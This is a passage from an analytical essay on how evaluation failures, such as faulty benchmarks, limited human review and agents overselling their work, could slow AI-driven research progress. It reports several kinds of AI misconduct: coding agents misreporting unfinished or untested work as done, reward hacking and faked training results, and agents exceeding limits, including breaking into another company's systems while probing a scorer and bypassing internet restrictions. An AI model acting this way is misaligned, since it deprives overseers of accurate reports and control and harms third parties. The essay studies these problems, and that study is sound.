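Severe overselling also occurs in ordinary programming, though rarely. Transluce used AI judges to examine 8,600 coding sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. A session counted as overselling if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work, even though the agent had the information to give an accurate one. Severe cases were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. They occurred in 1.8 per cent of the *SWE-chat* sessions.

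As with cheating, a low rate adds up over many attempts. At 1.8 per cent per session, a project of 40 sessions would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one severe case, if the sessions were independent. The figure also leaves out some of what Greenblatt describes. Transluce chose not to measure laziness, and found omissions hard to detect because a judge has to check the whole session to confirm that something is missing.

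Evidence on newer models is thin. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Greenblatt, who had seen only the published documents, guessed that it would oversell less than Opus 4.6 but that its worst behaviour might be more extreme. He gave Anthropic's claim limited weight because the company had also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favourably. A later LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo*, cites ten pages about Mythos Preview's misbehaviour in the Opus 4.7 system card. One reader's impression, that of the post's author, is that these pages are similar in spirit to Greenblatt's account.

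Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right if models behave well on typical tasks and badly on difficult ones. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to reward hack also became more deceptive. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer that mostly tested chats would have thought the problem was solved.

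Other companies' models may behave differently. Some people told Greenblatt that overselling is less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although they found Codex less competent on loosely specified work. Transluce's data can't confirm or rule out this difference, because people used different models for different tasks. A fair comparison would require testing each agent on the same tasks.

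### The cost of finding out late

A team loses the time spent on any failed experiment. If an agent presents the failure as a success, the team also loses the work it builds on the result, and may then have to search through weeks of changes for the cause. Suppose a team gives its agents 100 tasks that take a day each, and ten fail. If the agents report every failure, the team spends ten days repeating the work. If they report one of the ten as a success, and the team spends 11 days on work that depends on it before finding out, the team loses 21 days in total, more than twice as many.

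A false claim about which training method works better can take weeks of compute to check, but many other false claims are much easier to catch. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent said it had verified that a new link appeared on a web page it could not open. The user could check by glancing at the page.

The team may never discover the error, since many things can make a model slightly weaker. Greenblatt describes persistently feeling that a project is going well, then discovering that the agent has achieved much less than it seemed. This may be one reason people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

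Overselling also makes honest reports less useful. A researcher who knows that some reports are misleading, but not which ones, has to check them all or accept some errors. Greenblatt's checklists and reviewers reduced the number of unfinished tasks but slowed the work, and Opus 4.6 spent so long on the most thorough checklist that its overall performance got worse.

### Lack of ability or learned habit

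Whether better models will solve the problem depends partly on its cause. A model that fails to notice gaps in its work should improve as it becomes more capable, but if it has learned that confident reports earn higher scores, it may only get better at writing them.

Greenblatt thinks at least part of the behaviour is learned. When he asked agents whether they had completed all their instructions, they usually said right away that they had not, so they seem to have had the information. They tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong. They responded quickly to even slight hints from a person, but made excuses to AI reviewers. He tentatively suggests that, in training on hard-to-check tasks, models scored better by quietly skipping a difficult part than by trying it and visibly failing. He compares the behaviour to subconscious habits and motivated reasoning, and doesn't think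 the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

A model's admission of flaws when asked is weaker evidence than it seems. The question may prompt the model to check something it had overlooked. A sycophantic model may also confess because the question implies that something is wrong, as Claude 1.3 did in 2023. Greenblatt once asked an agent to look for issues when there were none, and it repeatedly asked him where the issue was. The flaws in his main examples were real, but finding out how much the admissions reveal would also require asking the same questions about work that was complete.

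Other observations suggest a lack of ability. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching the limit on how much text it could work with at once. Opus 4.6, which has a limit five times as high, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to the higher limit. Agents also replaced difficult requirements with easier ones that made the result worthless, and he thinks this was partly because they did not understand the task.

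Transluce separates the two causes by the evidence the agent had. If an agent misreads a log and reports success, Transluce treats this as a mistake, but if nothing in the session supports the claim, as with the sixteen empty replies, it treats the claim as a fabrication. This rule doesn't require knowing what the model believed, but many cases fall in between. The agent that claimed to have verified the link had written the code for it and seen the update go live, so it had good reason to expect the link to be there. Transluce still counted the claim as overselling, but called it a close decision.

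## Research results that are hard to check, and tests that measure the wrong thing

An AI agent can follow its instructions, report its work honestly and still mislead the company that runs it. The test it passed may be faulty, evidence on whether its idea works may take a year to arrive, or nobody may have time to examine what it did. Training models to behave better would not remove these problems, because they come from how the work is evaluated.

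### From faster code to research directions

Some research results take almost no work to check, while others take more work to check than to produce. The table ranks common research tasks from easiest to hardest to check, with rough times.

| Task | How a team checks the result | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Make a program run faster | Time both versions and compare their outputs | Minutes |
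| Make a small model predict text better | Train several copies with and without the change | Hours to days |
| Make a model better at coding | Run a benchmark | Hours to days |
| Change the design of the largest models | Train a full-size model | Months |
| Answer an open research question | Ask experts to examine the evidence | Days of expert time, sometimes without agreement |
| Choose next year's research direction | Wait for the results | A year or more |

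Large models are much harder to experiment on than small ones, partly because results vary randomly between runs. Take again the researcher who wants to order her training text from easiest to hardest. Suppose this lowers the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, but the error rates of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. She needs about 100 runs with ordered text and 100 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain by the usual statistical standard. If a small model trains in an hour on one chip, that takes 200 chip-hours, which a company can easily provide. If a full-size model trains for three months, the company gets only one run, which also includes dozens of other changes.

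If small experiments predict large-scale results well, a team can test many design changes on small models, and those changes move up the table.

With open research questions, a team also has to decide what counts as success. For example, a researcher who asks why a model behaves differently after training can't write a program to check whether an explanation is right.

Most of the evidence on how well AI does research comes from tasks that are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed dozens of evaluations and found that most give the agent a fixed measure to improve, then score the result automatically. CORE-Bench, *PostTrainBench*, Karpathy's autoresearch and Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision all work this way.

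### Tests that reject correct answers

An automatic score makes a task easy to check only if the score is accurate. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems, was supposed to guarantee accurate scores. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, after three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

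In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem called for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

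OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6 per cent. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, so by then most of the problems that the top-scoring model failed may have been faulty.

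A model can still pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. The test's problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training text. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. The model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. Using this information to solve the problem was not cheating, but the model's score overstated its skill.

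OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers put the figure at 34.1 per cent, and a review that relied mainly on AI agents put it at 27.4 per cent.

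*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong user's independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure for broken tasks, because some of those are too easy to pass rather than unsolvable. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the main fault the engineers saw was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

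The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps with incomplete fixes or remembered answers. Broken tasks could then account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise. The other 27 or more must have come from sound tasks, so a large part of the progress could be real. But the score alone doesn't show whether the true gain was closer to 27 points or 57, and models may also have remembered answers to some of the sound tasks.

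### How faulty tests affect training and the choice of ideas

Developers can build training exercises from the histories of software projects, as they do benchmarks, and the exercises can have the same faults. Suppose a model tries one exercise 100 times and fixes the bug in 20 attempts, but only two of those pass the tests because they happen to use the function name the tests require. Training makes attempts like those two more likely and treats the other 18 correct fixes as failures. Over many exercises, the model gets better at guessing the names other programmers chose, which is of little use in research. If none of the 100 attempts passes, the model learns nothing and the company has wasted the compute. Tests that check too little reward incomplete fixes.

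Faulty tests can also lead a team to pick the wrong idea. Suppose a benchmark has 70 sound tasks and 30 broken ones, and the current model passes 49 of the sound tasks and 6 of the broken ones. The team compares two changes to the model's training.

| Version | Sound tasks passed | Broken tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| Better training exercises | 53 | 6 | 59 |
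| More text from old software projects | 49 | 12 | 61 |

The extra text has only helped the model remember how programmers fixed old bugs, and doesn't make it better at new problems, but it produces the higher score. If the company has room for only one change in its next training run, it will choose the extra text.

Broken tasks distort such comparisons more as models improve. While models fail many sound tasks, a better model can score higher by solving more of them. Once two models both solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining difference between their scores comes from the broken ones. An unchanged benchmark can therefore be a good guide one year and a poor one the next. SWE-bench Verified had been in wide use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit.

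### Six days on an unpublished research question

An open research question has no test suite, so researchers usually rely on peer review, in which other experts read a paper and decide whether a conference should accept it. Their verdicts are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. The developer of an AI research system can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

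To get a more informed verdict, Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations. They took a central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent working on the question could not look up the findings. An author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

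One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal numbers directly. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when the data change. The agent had to design an alarm to detect harmful changes and ignore harmless ones.

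Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate allowance of computing power for experiments, and web access. People intervened only to work around a fault in the agent software, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents on their own reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 ("reject") and the paper on the alarm scored 1 ("strong reject").

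David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had apparently picked its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so the measure was partly circular. In the paper on the alarm, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model and found none that worked. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed that paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no such signal could work.

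Both agents settled on an approach too early. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It used the remaining time, more than 100 hours, to write a paper arguing that the alarm it had been looking for could not exist. Each agent had started with its most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas on thin evidence left it with the least interesting ones. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

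Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't redesign the experiments. This was partly because the AI reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviews were also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited it in their final reports.

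If AI reviewers can recognise bad research better than agents can avoid producing it, a developer could use the reviewers' verdicts as scores in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. Both of the papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right just as often.

They found no significant reward hacking. Assistant agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The agents also dropped more impressive-sounding claims when the evidence went against them. Nguyen praised the honesty of the paper he reviewed but criticised almost everything else about it.

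A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had mostly the same problems. Unlike the first agent, GPT-5.6 Sol worked with data that had changed naturally, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

Two case studies can't show how well agents handle research questions in general, and parts of the design may have made the agents look worse. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The original teams had also spent much longer and used far more computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited what the model would do in AI research. They disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement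 is near. Still, the reviewers' objections were specific, and most concerned choices that more time or computing power would not have changed.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, like these questions, and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If better scores account for most AI progress, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to write a good paper. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with the two rejections because it covers only tasks with a clear goal.

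### Why research taste is so hard to grade

Research taste is harder to evaluate than a finished paper, because a team sees results only for the directions it chose. If a project succeeds, one of the rejected projects might still have done better. If a project fails, the idea may have been bad, or the team may have carried it out badly.

Luck also makes it hard to tell good taste from average taste. Suppose an average researcher's choices of direction succeed 20 per cent of the time, and those of a researcher with excellent taste succeed 30 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 100 choices. At four choices a year, that takes over 25 years, and a company deciding whether to let a new model set its priorities can't wait that long.

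If the company asked experienced researchers whether the model's plans seem promising and trained the model on their answers, the model would learn to write plans that sound promising, just as training on approval teaches sycophancy.

The alarm project shows how easily an observer can misjudge an agent's research taste. The agent may have been right to drop the internal signals it tried, since Nguyen wrote that in his experience they do not work. Its only mistake may have been to conclude that nothing else would work. But because it rejected six approaches in 14 hours, it seems to have given up too soon.

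Faster research could make research taste easier to evaluate. If agents can finish a three-month project in a week, a company learns sooner which directions succeed, and it can try some it would otherwise have rejected. This helps most when the projects need little compute.

### More work than people can review

When no program can check a result, a person has to, and AI has increased the amount of work to check much faster than the number of people able to check it. The best data come from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

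| Measure | Increase after adopting all types of AI coding tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In the formula from the debate over compute, this corresponds to a ρ of −3, well below the values discussed there.

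The number of releases may understate the benefit, since each release could contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues can't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. In the four app marketplaces they looked at, the number of new apps had risen but total use of them had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

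A company can also avoid the bottleneck by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code. The company reached the goal after ten months.

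By then, the number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

The total amount of careful review still increased. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so although the share with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the number with one rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that a typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers dealt with the extra work mainly by approving more changes without comment.

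The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or much of the earlier human review had not been necessary. But reversals and quick fixes reveal only faults that someone notices soon. He and colleagues say they could have missed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

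The decline in review is less clear in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as before coding agents became available. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

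The review rate was much lower for the contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, at under 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so AI can't explain the whole difference from other contributors, though it could explain the later fall. Some AI use leaves no trace, so the group without signs of AI probably includes some AI-written code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less review in a different set of open-source projects, where most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. These newcomers may have been making simpler changes, though reviewers might be expected to check newcomers' work more carefully.

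None of these studies examined work inside a leading AI company. They also covered code review, which is easier than reviewing research. A code reviewer mainly has to decide whether a change works and fits the rest of the program. Someone reviewing an experiment also has to decide whether the comparison was fair, whether the data were suitable and whether the conclusion follows. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading one agent's paper in depth takes an expert days. If it takes two days, 100 agents that each write a paper every six days would need more than 30 experts reviewing full time, with no time left for their own research.

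## How far evaluation failures would slow the loop

Evaluation failures can slow AI progress in four ways. Checking can take so much of people's time that faster AI barely helps. Teams can lose work because someone misjudged it. Models can improve mainly at the tasks that graders score. And a serious incident can make a company stop work. There is little data on how large these effects are, but arithmetic with invented numbers can separate the failures that would only delay the feedback loop from those that could stop it sustaining itself.

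### Checking as a bottleneck

AI can't make a whole project much faster if people still check the results at their old speed. Suppose checking took a share *c* of the original project time. If checking becomes *b* times faster and everything else becomes *a* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (*c*/*b* + (1 − *c*)/*a*)

As an illustration, take a project that used to last 100 days, 20 of which went on checking.

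| Case | Checking | Everything else | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 days | 80 days | 100 days | none |
| AI makes everything else 20 times faster | 20 days | 4 days | 24 days | 4.2 times |
| AI also makes checking 4 times faster | 5 days | 4 days | 9 days | 11 times |
| AI's work takes half as long again to check | 30 days | 4 days | 34 days | 2.9 times |

The last case could arise if nobody on the team planned the experiment or wrote the code, because the reviewer would then have to work out what the agent did before judging it.

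Checking takes 20 days of the 24-day project, so making the AI twice as fast again would save only two days. Anthropic describes a similar shift toward checking among its engineers, who now direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own.

The feedback loop weakens for the same reason. In the earlier example with a total of 1.12, a 1 per cent gain in capabilities sped up discovery by 0.9 per cent. If checking takes five-sixths of the project and doesn't speed up, the same gain speeds up discovery by only about 0.15 per cent, and the total falls to 0.52. A permanent checking bottleneck would therefore end self-sustaining acceleration, however good models became at everything else. If checking sped up as much as the other work, the total would stay at 1.12.

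The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a fixed amount of checking as indispensable. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks can partly replace one another. For example, a team short of reviewers could have agents repeat an experiment ten times instead of asking an expert to study one run closely. Suppose AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do 20 per cent of the tasks. If tasks could not replace one another, research output could rise at most fivefold. Under Tadepalli's assumption, it could rise about 62-fold. The much lower substitutability that Demirer and colleagues estimated for ordinary software gives a ceiling of about 8.5-fold. Neither figure measures how well extra experiments can replace careful checking, so the true ceiling could be almost anywhere in this range.

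It is also unclear how much time checking takes. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could usefully publish, including their spending on staff, on experiments and on running agents. The list omits time spent on checking, the number most needed for the formula.

A company can also avoid the bottleneck by checking less, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did. Suppose the team with the 24-day project checks half of its results. Checking then takes 10 days and the whole project takes 14, so the speed-up rises from 4.2 to 7.1 times. If a quarter of the unchecked results are wrong, one in eight of all results is useless, but the team still produces good results 6.25 times as fast as before AI.

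Skipping the checks is a mistake only if each wrong result ruins, on average, more than about two others. That is unlikely when results are independent, but much more likely when agents build on each other's notes. A company that responds to the bottleneck sensibly, project by project, may therefore have less delay but more waste.

### Constant and growing waste

Suppose a lab always loses 30 per cent of its research to hacked scores, oversold results and good ideas that it wrongly rejects. At any given level of efficiency, it makes useful discoveries 30 per cent more slowly than it otherwise would. But the condition for self-sustaining acceleration stays the same, because it depends on percentage changes. When capabilities rise by 1 per cent, the useful 70 per cent of the research speeds up by the same percentage as all of it would have, so the total in the example stays at 1.12. Progress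 follows the same accelerating path but takes about 1.4 times as long to reach each point.

The result changes if the usable share of research falls as capabilities rise. Suppose it falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in capabilities, an elasticity of −0.2. A 1 per cent rise in capabilities then speeds up useful discovery by 0.7 per cent instead of 0.9. The total becomes 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.96, which is below 1, so the loop fizzles out.

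| Research lost | Total | First doubling of efficiency | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 12 months | about 5 months |
| Always 30% | 1.12 | 17 months | about 7.5 months |
| 30% at first, then growing | 0.96 | 18 months | 24 months |

The labs in the last two rows both start by losing 30 per cent of their research, and their first doublings take almost equally long. But by the start of the eleventh doubling, the lab with growing waste is losing 77 per cent. A company would have to measure its waste more than once to learn whether it was growing.

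Small changes matter so much in this example because the total starts close to 1. The usable share has to fall by only about 10 per cent with each doubling of capabilities to cancel the acceleration. If the total were 1.5 instead of 1.12, the share would have to fall by about 35 per cent with each doubling. Evaluation failures could therefore determine whether a loop near the threshold accelerates, but a much stronger loop would probably accelerate despite them.

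Waste may also stop growing. If the usable share fell to 35 per cent and stayed there, the loss would be constant, so the total would return to 1.12 and progress would accelerate again from a lower speed. Waste cannot shrink below zero, so a lab that loses 30 per cent of its research can raise its useful output by at most 43 per cent by eliminating the loss. While waste is shrinking, the loop looks stronger than it is, because the part of the gain that comes from reducing waste must end.

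For a loop below the threshold, constant waste matters even less in the long run, because growth depends on adding staff and chips. If these triple every year, they make up for a 30 per cent loss of research effort in about four months. The lab ends up growing as fast as it would have without the waste, but about four months behind.

Waste that grows as capabilities rise would do more damage even there. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each point on the capabilities index adds about 9 per cent to research effort. If the usable share fell by 2 per cent with each point, each point would add only about 7 per cent, and a one-off gain of one point would eventually grow to about 1.8 points instead of 2.3. The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, so it probably accounts for the failures they noticed but not those they missed.

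### Whether waste grows with capability

Models' research decisions are improving, which suggests that they may come to waste less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of choices made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made better choices than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing better experiments saves compute even if nobody checks the results more carefully.

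METR's latest tests are less encouraging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of what public models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, both of which require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

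The first result is particularly relevant to AI research, because a company that wanted AI to take over checking would need it to design good tests. But both results show how good models' judgement was when they were tested, and the question here is whether it is improving. Even if this year's model designs no useful evaluations, it may be closer to designing one than its predecessor was.

Cunningham and colleagues report a similar contrast from the developers' system cards. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they have low success rates on complex debugging problems. Debugging is much like checking, because both involve finding out why a result is wrong.

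If models keep improving faster at producing work than at checking it, people will have to do more of the checking or let more errors through. Reward hacking may not decline, since companies will continue to give better models harder tasks.

If AI comes to lead research, people would also see fewer of the intermediate steps at which they now catch mistakes. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. However, a company that found its agents unreliable would probably hand over work more slowly, which would limit the waste but also reduce the speed-up.

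The waste from evaluation failures will probably shrink on tasks with sound automatic tests, but it could easily grow on open-ended tasks. The effect on the loop depends on how much of AI research is of each kind, which outsiders don't know.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Models can also make real progress that is less useful than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help find better algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. They call this a strong simplification because skills such as programming belong to both.

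Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow capabilities. A model needs to be good at finding faster training methods, but not at managing a hospital. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while models improved slowly at most other work.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of each algorithmic gain reaches them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is accelerating with a total of 1.12, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the pass-through to broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, which is below 1, so their growth slows. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would improve about 2.3 times as fast as at the start, and broad capabilities about 0.6 times as fast.

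Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a shortage of data may hold back other skills. Weak evaluation could also hold those skills back. Even if no model ever cheated, a better method of reinforcement learning would do much more to improve skills that a program can check than skills such as choosing a research direction.

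Whether this slows the core loop depends on which skills AI research needs. If researchers can make most of the remaining improvements by raising well-defined scores, narrow progress is enough to keep the loop going. If they also need new ideas and good judgement, the loop runs quickly until the easy improvements run out, then slows to the pace at which people can supply those ideas and that judgement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents may make solid progress on benchmarks but be less useful for major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

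They also describe how narrow progress could spread. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while people use them. Such a method could improve many skills that nobody had trained. The slowdown from poor evaluation would then be temporary, but nobody can say whether such a method exists or how soon an agent would find it.

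Memorised answers and faulty tests can also inflate scores, but they do not necessarily bias the calculation of whether the loop sustains itself. If a quarter of every measured gain is false, each real point is worth more research effort than the company thinks, but each algorithmic improvement produces fewer real points. These two errors cancel when the company multiplies the terms, unless the false share changes over time or differs between models, as it would if new models found more ways to pass faulty tests.

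Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this could bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, alongside slow progress in messier fields. People outside AI companies could then underestimate how fast the core loop was running, while people who looked only at benchmarks could overestimate how much it would change things elsewhere.

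### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the breach and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Agents' interest in a scorer usually wastes some of a team's compute, but in this case it contributed to an attack on another company.

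OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the first pauses in the table. Press Trust of India reported the broader pause at OpenAI in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
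|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, from September | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

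The September pause affected the core feedback loop most directly. A research agent has to use tools to edit code or start an experiment, so a company that stops its best models from using tools also loses its best research agents.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The evaluation itself worked, since the tests found the problem before the release. Shelving a release costs the company revenue that it could have spent on chips, but it doesn't by itself prevent staff from using the model for research.

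A single short pause has little effect on annual progress. A company that made no progress for two weeks would lose about 4 per cent of its progress for the year, and four such pauses would raise the loss to about 15 per cent. The real loss could be smaller, because other projects continue and researchers can analyse results they already have. It could be larger if investigating the failure takes up the time of the people who would normally run the experiments.

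How often pauses occur matters more than how long any one lasts. If incidents stay equally common as models improve, they take up a constant share of research time and only delay the loop. If more capable agents cause more serious incidents that take longer to investigate, the share of time lost grows with capability, and a loop that was barely sustaining itself could stop doing so.

The delays that Anthropic announced in November apply even without an incident. The postponement of the next pretraining run is a one-time delay, but every frontier model must wait 14 days before it can help improve future ones. The three internal models that The Indian Express lists finished training roughly six weeks apart. If each wait added its full 14 days, a six-week cycle would take eight weeks, a third longer. The actual effect should be smaller, because staff can keep using the previous model during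 the wait. But if AI later shortened the cycle to a week or two, the wait would become the main limit on its speed.

A pause at one company does little to slow its competitors. How much the whole industry slows depends on whether several leading companies pause at once or an incident leads governments to impose rules on all of them.

### Reasons to expect a small slowdown

Much of the work of making models more capable can be measured in ways that are easy and hard to fool for long. For example, researchers can test whether a model predicts unseen text better than the previous one. The data Anthropic showed METR included records of this kind, such as how fully its training programs used the chips and how much data its models needed. An agent can falsify one of these measurements, as o1-preview did when it replaced a training step with a copied model, but the deception fails as soon as someone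 trains a larger model with the same code and tests it on new data.

Developers also test promising ideas more than once. In the earlier example, a test passed 8 of 10 real improvements and 9 of 90 worthless ones. If the team gives the 17 ideas that passed a second, independent test of the same accuracy, it can expect to keep about six of the real improvements and one of the worthless ones. These 17 extra tests would raise the share of real improvements among the ideas it keeps from 47 to 88 per cent.

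A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. An agent that has learned to exploit a grader will exploit it again, and rerunning a benchmark with faulty tasks repeats the same errors. Repeated testing is therefore good at catching results that were due to chance, but less good at catching reward hacking unless the team changes the data, the grader or the size of the model.

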